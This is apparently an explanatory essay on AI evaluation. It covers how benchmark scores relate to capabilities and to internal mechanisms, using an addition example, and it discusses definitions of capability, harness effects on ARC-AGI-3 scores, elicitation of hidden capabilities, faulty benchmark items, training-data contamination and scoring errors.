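# Benchmark scores and underlying mechanisms as measures of what AI systems can do

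## What scores, capabilities and mechanisms are

Benchmark scores are the usual evidence for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a system's score is a measure of how often it succeeded. Researchers use scores to compare systems and track progress, and policymakers use them to gauge what current systems can do. Another kind of evidence is a system's mechanism, the internal parts and steps that produce its output on a task. Systems with the same score can work in very different ways, which affects how they handle tasks outside the benchmark.

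Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. He points out that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark and want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

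### Benchmarks, items and scores

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The term comes from educational testing, where NCME's *Assessment Glossary* uses it for anything on a test that requires choosing an answer, constructing one or performing a task. The simplest score is the number of correct answers, usually given as a percentage of the items.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and described each one by the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for the phenomenon, and the metric that turns answers into numbers. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it agrees with the reference answer and ignores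 the working behind it. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

A benchmark's items are nearly always a sample from a much larger set its makers could have used, and the choice of sample matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would be a poor guide to its ability to handle larger numbers.

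### Capabilities and constructs

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of items that share the same conditions. A single wrong answer is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks a capability, since the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread a correct reply.

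Researchers can test some capabilities directly. To find out whether a system can add two-digit numbers, they give it two-digit numbers to add. No single task amounts to reasoning ability, however. It is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct. The idea comes from psychology, and its classic statement is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

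AI evaluation was late to take up construct validity. Bean and colleagues report that 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark they introduced. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman describe a typical mismatch, in which the claim is about mathematical reasoning but the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems. The gap is wider for broader constructs. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

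### Language models, weights and activations

Most of the systems whose capabilities are now in dispute are large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one new token at a time. The way a number is split into tokens may not follow its decimal places. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, took in 940 as one token but split 941 into 9 and 41, which helps explain why such models could struggle with long sums.

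The model is a very long calculation. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. A large model has billions of them, and training changes them little by little so that the model's predictions fit real text better. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

A programmer can learn how ordinary software adds by reading its code, but nobody writes a method of addition into a language model's weights. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by the AI company Anthropic about its Claude models, explains that the models learn their own strategies during training and that these strategies are opaque to the developers. Researchers therefore have to discover the mechanism, and a score is often the only evidence they have when they start.

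### Three ways to add

A benchmark could test the addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by including all 10,000 ordered pairs and counting an answer as correct only if it is exactly the sum. Unlike most benchmarks, this one would contain every item of the task it stands for. A system that scores 100% and always gives the same answer to the same pair can therefore add any two numbers in the range. The following three systems do so.

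The stored table has 10,000 entries, one for each pair. Given 47 + 36, it finds the entry for that pair and returns 83. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar but far larger machine, which held a prepared reply to anything a questioner might ask.

The column adder uses the method children learn at school. It adds 7 and 6 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. It needs the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. It uses the carrying rule on 4,500 of the 10,000 items, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add to ten or more.

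To add two numbers, the estimator marks off a length for each, lays the lengths end to end and reads the total from a ruler, with an error of at most 4. Separately, it looks up the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers. It then returns the number closest to the ruler reading that ends in that digit. For 47 + 36, the ruler might show 80 and the last digit is 3, so the estimator returns 83. This always works within the range, because the true sum is at most 4 from the reading, while any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 from the true sum and so at least 6 from the reading. The estimator never carries a digit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a broadly similar method inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

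All three systems return the same 10,000 answers, so their results can't be used to tell them apart. A score of 100% does rule out some mechanisms, such as a column adder that drops its carries, which would get 5,500 items right. But it doesn't show which of the remaining mechanisms a system uses, even though the benchmark already includes every possible item.

Three-digit numbers separate them. The sum of 472 and 369 is 841.

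- The stored table has no entry for this pair and returns nothing. To cover all numbers up to 999 it would need a million entries.
- The column adder writes 1 and carries 1, writes 4 and carries 1, then writes 8. It returns 841, provided that its rule repeats for as many columns as the numbers have. A version with exactly two columns built in would fail.
- The estimator has to shrink the lengths tenfold to fit them on the same ruler, so its error can now reach 40. If the ruler shows 810, the estimator returns 811, which is wrong by 30 and has the correct last digit.

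Anyone who knew the mechanisms in enough detail could have predicted these results, including the kind of mistake the estimator makes. The description "adds by columns" would not be enough, because it leaves out whether the rule repeats. Real language models have similar limits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the models it tested tended to get the leading digit of a three-digit sum right only when looking one column ahead was enough to determine the carry.

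### Performance, mechanism and dependence

People can cite a score of 100% on the 10,000 sums to support claims that need quite different evidence. The most modest claim is that the system adds numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, which is a claim about performance. The benchmark shows this for sums in the format it used. Whether the system can also add numbers written as words, or given in a story about apples, is still a question about performance, and testing it on such problems would answer it.

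A claim about mechanism, such as the claim that the system adds by carrying, is stronger. Testing more two-digit sums can't establish it, because all three systems get them right. The evidence has to come from problems on which the candidate mechanisms give different answers, such as three-digit sums, or from looking inside the system.

Another kind of claim is about dependence, that a system which adds this well must also be able to do something else, such as carry or add longer numbers. People readily make this inference because it is usually right about other people. A child who can add any pair of two-digit numbers has almost certainly learned the column method, which also works for three digits. The inference relies on background knowledge of how children learn to add. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*,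 warns that readers do the same with language models. Told that a model can reason, they understand the word as they would of a person, generalise broadly about the model's behaviour, and assume that it has the related capabilities. The same inference would be wrong about the stored table, which can neither carry nor add longer numbers.

### Realisation and necessitation

Claims about mechanism and claims about dependence are easy to confuse because both link one capability to something else. This section uses two terms to distinguish them.

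A mechanism, or a set of simpler capabilities, *realises* a capability in a system when having that capability consists, in that system, of the mechanism or set working. In the column adder, single-digit addition together with carrying realises two-digit addition, and the adder has no further ability to add beyond those steps. If an engineer disables the carry, the system fails 4,500 items that it used to get right. In the stored table, looking up entries realises the same capability, and deleting one entry makes the system fail one item.

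Capability B *necessitates* capability A when no system of a stated kind can have B and lack A. The claim covers every system of that kind, including those nobody has built, so one counterexample refutes it. Correct two-digit addition does not necessitate carrying, because the stored table gives correct sums without carrying. Carrying still helps to realise addition in the system that uses it.

If "carrying" means only giving the correct tens digit whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, then the table can carry, and correct addition necessitates carrying. But this is trivial because those answers are among the 10,000, just as adding correctly from 0 to 99 necessitates adding correctly from 0 to 9. The interesting claim treats carrying as a step in which the system registers that a column has reached ten and uses this in the next column. A claim of necessitation is therefore unclear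 unless A is defined as either a result or a way of reaching it.

The claim also has to specify the kind of system, since whether it is true can depend on that. Suppose it covers only systems too small to store 10,000 entries. This rules out the table, but the estimator is still a counterexample. Suppose instead that it covers only systems that work from right to left, see one column at a time, and can pass information from each column to the next. Compare 41 + 32 = 73 with 45 + 37 = 82. The tens digits being added are 4 and 3 in both sums, but the tens digit of the answer is 7 in one and 8 in the other. A system that sees only the 4 and the 3 at that point cannot get both sums right unless it has received information from the previous column about whether those digits added up to ten or more. For systems of this kind, correct addition does require carrying.

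One capability can have several mechanisms behind it, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Systems can follow different procedures, as the column adder and the estimator do, or the same procedure with different parts, as a child with a pencil and a mechanical calculator do. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 29 small language-model-style networks that add accurately using the same algorithm but vary in how they implement it. A system could also combine methods, storing the most common sums and computing the rest. The distinction between storing and computing is not entirely sharp, because the column adder also relies on a table, whose 100 entries it reuses for every column.

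It is unknown how far this applies to more complex capabilities. Freiesleben notes that researchers have so far traced mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition, and not convincingly for anything as complex as reasoning. But the addition example already shows two inferences that an evaluator cannot make. If she searches a model for a carrying step and finds none, she cannot conclude that the model is unable to add. If she does find one, she has learned how that model adds, but not how another model with the same score does.

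## Stating which capability is being claimed

The claim "the model can add" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which numbers the model has to add, how often it may go wrong, how the tester should pose the question, or whether the model may use a calculator. Two evaluators who make different choices on these points can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

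The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out what a capability claim has to specify. They adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities, that a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. Similarly, they argue, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Since a language model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, much of their argument is about defining the word in a way that does not require the model to be an agent.

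### Queries, success and conditions

An evaluator first chooses queries, which are particular cases of the task, and a success condition, which defines what counts as doing the task. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it returns 57. The queries should resemble those the model will receive in use. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If it will mostly receive reviews of romantic comedies, the test should mostly contain those.

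The same query can be given to a model as different texts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and a model may answer one correctly and not the other. The wording is therefore one of the background conditions, as is the way the software picks each token from the model's predictions. Harding and Sharadin compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where an expert is checking vases for forgeries. He will do worse in the dark, but he still has his expertise.

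A benchmark fixes one set of queries and one success condition, which makes it useful for testing a capability but unsuitable for defining one. Most capabilities have no benchmark, including very specific ones such as organising a particular person's calendar. For some capabilities, such as making new mathematical discoveries, nobody could write down the right answers in advance.

The model also has to succeed reliably, because a program that printed tokens at random would occasionally print a correct sum. How reliably it must succeed depends on the claim. A tester checking whether a model can produce hate speech may be concerned if it does so even once.

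### What "trying" means for a model

A simple definition is that a model has a capability if it reliably gives right answers under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers use something like this definition, and that it is too generous. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model returns 57, which is correct, but it has only copied a number. By writing the answer into every prompt, the evaluator could get a perfect score on an addition test from any model that can copy.

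They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the queries, it succeeds at X whenever it is "trying" to do X. They say a model is "trying" to do X when doing X is the aim that best explains its output. An aim here is a way of predicting outputs, so the model does not need to have intentions. One explanation is better than another if it better predicts what the model would have returned had the input been different.

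A tester can use inputs and outputs alone to check whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34. If it is, its answer should change when she changes 23 to 24 and stay the same when she only rewords the question. A model told to output 57 fails the first part because it still returns 57 for 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may return 57 by luck, but it fails the second part because its answer can change when she writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. The tester has to choose numbers that change the sum, since 24 + 33 is also 57.

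A system can try in this sense and still fail. A column adder that drops its carries returns 73 for 47 + 36 and 74 for 48 + 36. Its answers depend on the numbers it is given, so it is trying to add. Its wrong answers therefore count against the claim that it can add, in a way that a refusal to answer does not.

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Choose the queries and the success condition.
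2. Run the queries under several sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test fixed in advance to decide which outputs are attempts, and discard the others.
4. Find out how often the attempts succeed under each set of conditions.
5. Attribute the capability to the model if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums, refuses 100 of them and gets 855 of the remaining 900 right. Its benchmark score would be 85.5%, but its success rate on the sums it attempted would be 95%. If it had attempted only 40 sums and got 38 right, that rate would also be 95%, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can do sums. Harding and Sharadin warn against attributing a capability to a model that attempts only a narrow range of the queries.

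The definition has a problem with models that never attempt the task. If training made a model incapable of even attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, and Harding and Sharadin suggest adopting an existing solution. It requires that some action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of performing it, and that attempting this action would lead the model to do X.

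Harding and Sharadin's test also has limits as evidence. For translation, almost any change to the input text changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. Researchers also can't use inputs and outputs alone to distinguish two aims that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that in such cases researchers may have to look inside the model.

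### Where the model ends

A language model takes in a list of tokens and scores every token that could come next. It cannot hold a conversation without other software, which splits the text into tokens and uses the scores to choose the next one. Commercial products also add hidden instructions, filters, search tools and programs that run code. An evaluator has to decide which of these components belong to the system whose capability she is judging.

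Harding and Sharadin count only the scoring function as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this as a convention, chosen because researchers vary the other software from one test to the next. Whatever stays fixed in every test can reasonably count as part of the model. Where the boundary is drawn can affect whether a system counts as having a capability. If a filter blocked every harmful reply, the product could not give one, but the model inside it would keep the ability.

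Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the boundary. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline. A harness, the software that connects a model to a test, shows the model each screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of its history the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's newest model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history.

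| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, with its own visible notes as its only memory of its earlier thinking. It scored 99.9% at high effort, with OpenAI software that preserves that thinking. With that software at maximum effort, it scored 98.6%.

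Under Harding and Sharadin's boundary, both systems contain the same model. The higher figure is the better guide to what that model can do, because a capability needs only one set of conditions in which it reliably appears. The adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning rather than supplying answers. The lower figure is also useful, because it measures how well Astra does under the Standard harness, where it must decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games when it keeps its earlier reasoning is separate from the claim that it can learn them from notes it selects, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

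OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

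A comparison between models is misleading if the harness changes along with the model. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

A fair comparison may not always need identical conditions. ARC Prize compares companies' models using the Standard harness because it gives them all the same minimal interface. Harding and Sharadin argue that the same conditions can hold one model back more than another, so they would give each model the conditions that suit it best, as long as it is still attempting the task. Their approach is better for finding out what each model can do. But it also rewards developers for finding good conditions, so anyone who wants to know how models perform without such help has reason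 to prefer a common harness.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human players in its tests had no such tools.

### Failure and elicitation

If a capability claim means only that a model can do a task under some set of conditions, its failure under a different set can't refute the claim. The model may need better elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, sampling and training that testers use to bring out its best performance.

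Elicitation can help by getting the model to attempt the right task or by making its attempts more successful. Harding and Sharadin place worked examples in the first group, because they clarify the task, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, in the second. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think the model usually keeps the ability, because cleverly written prompts can get around the refusals and a little further training can remove them.

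Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a capability before ordinary prompts could bring it out. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. To succeed, a generator had to vary colour and size independently. A separate program judged whether each picture had the right colour and size.

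With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on saved copies from different stages of training. One method strengthened or weakened the part of the generator's internal signal that stood for a concept such as blue. The other exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

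The interventions appear to have revealed an existing ability rather than created it. Neither method retrained the generator, and both failed when the researchers applied them before about 6,000 training steps. Park and colleagues also took the component that processes requests from a fully trained generator and put it into earlier copies of the same generator. Those copies drew the right pictures from about the same point in training. This suggests that the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles, but the ordinary request was not reaching the parts that did so.

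In another experiment, an image generator was trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts did not get it to produce such images within 2 million training steps, but intervening on its internal signals did. Most of the evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, and the researchers call for more work on real data. The experiments show that a capability can be present but hidden from ordinary prompts, but not how often this happens in large language models.

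A claim that a model *cannot* do something is harder to support than a claim that it can, because the evaluator can test only some of the possible conditions. She should therefore report which prompts, tools and interventions she tried. If she retrained the model, Harding and Sharadin would count the result as a new model. They still accept the new model's success as indirect evidence about the original if the retraining took very little computing power, and they suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

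The conditions also have to match the use the evaluator has in mind. Someone with a copy of the weights can adjust a model's internal signals, which could give them access to a hidden capability that a customer typing into a website cannot reach.

### Whether to include the mechanism

A system can meet Harding and Sharadin's definition whatever its mechanism. The stored table of 10,000 sums changes its answer when the numbers change, and it always succeeds, so by their definition it can add two-digit numbers. They accept this kind of result, and think that someone who had memorised every Ming dynasty vase could tell real ones from forgeries, even though he would be using memory. If he had memorised only the vases in the test, his score would not show that he could tell real vases from forgeries.

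Many people would add that the table does not *understand* addition. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort views of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on model-based accounts it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. "Model" here means this internal representation, not the whole AI system.

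A thought experiment compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements of real falls. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76% of the test items right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in benchmark performance will rank LOOK-UP higher. Someone who treats the score only as indirect evidence of understanding can rank EQUATION higher, because it represents the relation between time and distance. These two people could disagree about the ranking even if they agreed on every fact about the programs.

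An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, because abilities extend beyond the test. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5, LOOK-UP cannot answer for 2.5, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use benchmarks as evidence for a more general ability. It is hard to decide how general that ability is. Success with objects falling in a vacuum may show an understanding of falling objects, or only of falling objects in a vacuum.

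Model-based accounts have a different difficulty. Researchers must decide which internal features matter and find a way to detect them. The system must also be able to use those features correctly. If someone's brain contained Newton's law of gravitation but she regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say that she understood it. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts, but recommend that researchers state which one they are using. The choice matters to evaluators because enough testing can settle whether a system understands addition on an ability-based account, whereas even perfect answers are only indirect evidence on a model-based one.

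### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent. Block defends the view that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently.

Block's example is the conversation machine mentioned earlier. Its makers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies sound sensible. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all the lines so far and prints the next one. The machine passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, but it only searches a list. Any intelligence in its replies came from the people who prepared them. Block concludes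 that sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies also matters.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn. The machine must then be prepared for 10³⁰ sequences of sentences after 10 turns, and 10⁸¹ after 27 turns, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Shieber makes the point rigorously in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by calculating how much information physical space can hold and communicate. He summarises the argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) and concludes that a memorising machine could not pass a test longer than a few seconds.

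This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that a real system is holding long, unrestricted conversations using a complete table, but it does not refute Block's logical point. If the machine is conceivable, intelligence does not follow from behaviour alone. The physical limit is an extra premise about which systems can exist.

The physical reply also depends on the number of possible conversations being enormous, and most benchmarks are tiny by comparison. A table of 10,000 sums fits easily on any computer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks memorised random labels for millions of items, so there was no rule to learn. A language model trained on a benchmark's questions could therefore pass from memory without breaking any physical limit. Millière and Buckner suggest treating pure memorisation as a null hypothesis, to be accepted until evidence rules it out, and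 they argue that language models do more than memorise.

An evaluator can test a model on every two-digit sum, so she can claim that it adds two-digit numbers without studying how it does so. If she claims that it can add numbers of any length, she can't test every case, and part of her evidence may have to come from how the model adds.

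## Checking that a score can be trusted

An evaluator who can't test every case has to generalise from the items she did test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify this. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent random draws from the tasks the claim is about, and there must be enough of them. The marks must also be correct, which depends on the items and the scoring rule. If any of these requirements isn't met, the score may be misleading even about performance, and anyone who then studies the mechanism behind it may be explaining an error in the test.

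### How often benchmark makers check

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how often benchmark makers attend to these matters. The researchers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the benchmark's target, items, scoring and claims.

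Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, which has many possible definitions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3%, the authors took all their items from readily available datasets, so they had little reason to think the items represented the wider task.

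These percentages are approximate because the coding required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

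- Define the target, and measure its components separately if it has any.
- Measure only the target. If answers must be in a particular format, for instance, test separately whether models can produce that format.
- Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
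- Test for contamination, and keep some items private.
- Report the number of items and the uncertainty in every main score.
- Analyse the errors, to find out whether models fail for lack of the target ability or for some other reason.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of its target.

They apply this list to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and judge the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. But its makers did not analyse models' errors, and contamination has probably helped raise scores over the years.

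### Faulty items

An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, its question is ambiguous, or its marking depends on something the question left out. Most of these faults lower scores because correct answers lose marks, but others raise scores because wrong answers are accepted.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the project's code from before the developers addressed it. The model must change the code so that it passes all of a set of automatic tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and discarded many as faulty. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models' limits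 or faults in the problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and serious faults were found in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

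The figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they should be more common among failed problems. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit left out the other 362 problems. Overly strict tests are probably rare among those, because o3 consistently passed them. Overly lenient tests could be more common there, and an audit of failures would miss them. The original SWE-bench had some tests that were too lenient. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier project, UTBoost, which strengthened that benchmark's tests and exposed incorrect solutions that had passed.

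If no ordinary solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for better programming to raise it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

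Error rates vary widely between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, contain errors. For its own evaluation, the team reviewed every item that at least one of the strongest comparison models got wrong. It removed 5.3% of 69,168 items overall, but 18.2% of those in one benchmark, MedAraBench.

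Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors first look for signs of faulty items. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated reviewers found more major faults when they examined records of models' attempts as well as the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the models' rankings. Another method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. If strong models miss an item that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the items flagged by a method of this kind were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

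### Answers seen in training

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

Contamination can also hide faults in the items. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail, remembered from training, that the real software had introduced this setting at about version 4.1. A better programmer who didn't know this could have failed the tests.

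To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, did so when given only a task's ID.

Such a probe can show that a model has seen an item but, as *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) points out, it can never show that the model hasn't, and it doesn't measure how much of the score is due to the exposure. To measure that, researchers need experiments in which they control the training data.

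Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Scores barely improved with up to 10 copies but rose sharply at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning how to do the mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million weights, and without contamination these models could solve almost none of the problems. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many copies would inflate the score of a large model that already knows some mathematics.

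*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and programming tasks whose answers were impossible to work out. Each task offered four options, and an arbitrary private code determined which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. A version that had not seen the answer was right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answer in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain varied too much to serve as a standard correction for other contaminated scores.

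Singh's models kept a gain of 3.2 to 10.3 points when he reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed their structure but kept the answers the same. Reworded items can give evidence about a model's mechanism, but a score that survives rewording may still reflect contamination.

Outside such experiments, auditors often don't know what a model was trained on and have to infer it from the model's predictions. One method compares how well the model predicts the benchmark's text with how well it predicts similar text that was certainly not in its training data. Another, called CoDeC, measures how the model's predictions for a benchmark item change when another example from the same benchmark is added to the prompt. The example usually improves the predictions if the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, but helps less, or makes them worse, if it was.

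Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detection methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the right answer was known. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The comparison with unseen text gave false positives when the two texts differed in ways unrelated to training. In one set of 32 cases, CoDeC gave a positive result every time, but the models had trained on the text in only 16. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are better evidence than any of these methods. A private set of new items is a further safeguard, as long as developers don't see it.

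### The scoring rule

The rule for marking answers can change a score even when the items are sound and the model has never seen them. Software that marks mathematical answers, for example, has to recognise that 0.5 and ½ are equal. A simple way to check the software is to give it the reference solutions, which should score 100%. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a widely used evaluation program, the reference solutions to the MATH benchmark scored about 70%. They worked with the developers to correct the fault, but warn that some earlier results from the program may be wrong.

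Other scoring decisions have no obvious answer. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced one in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks are mainly in software.

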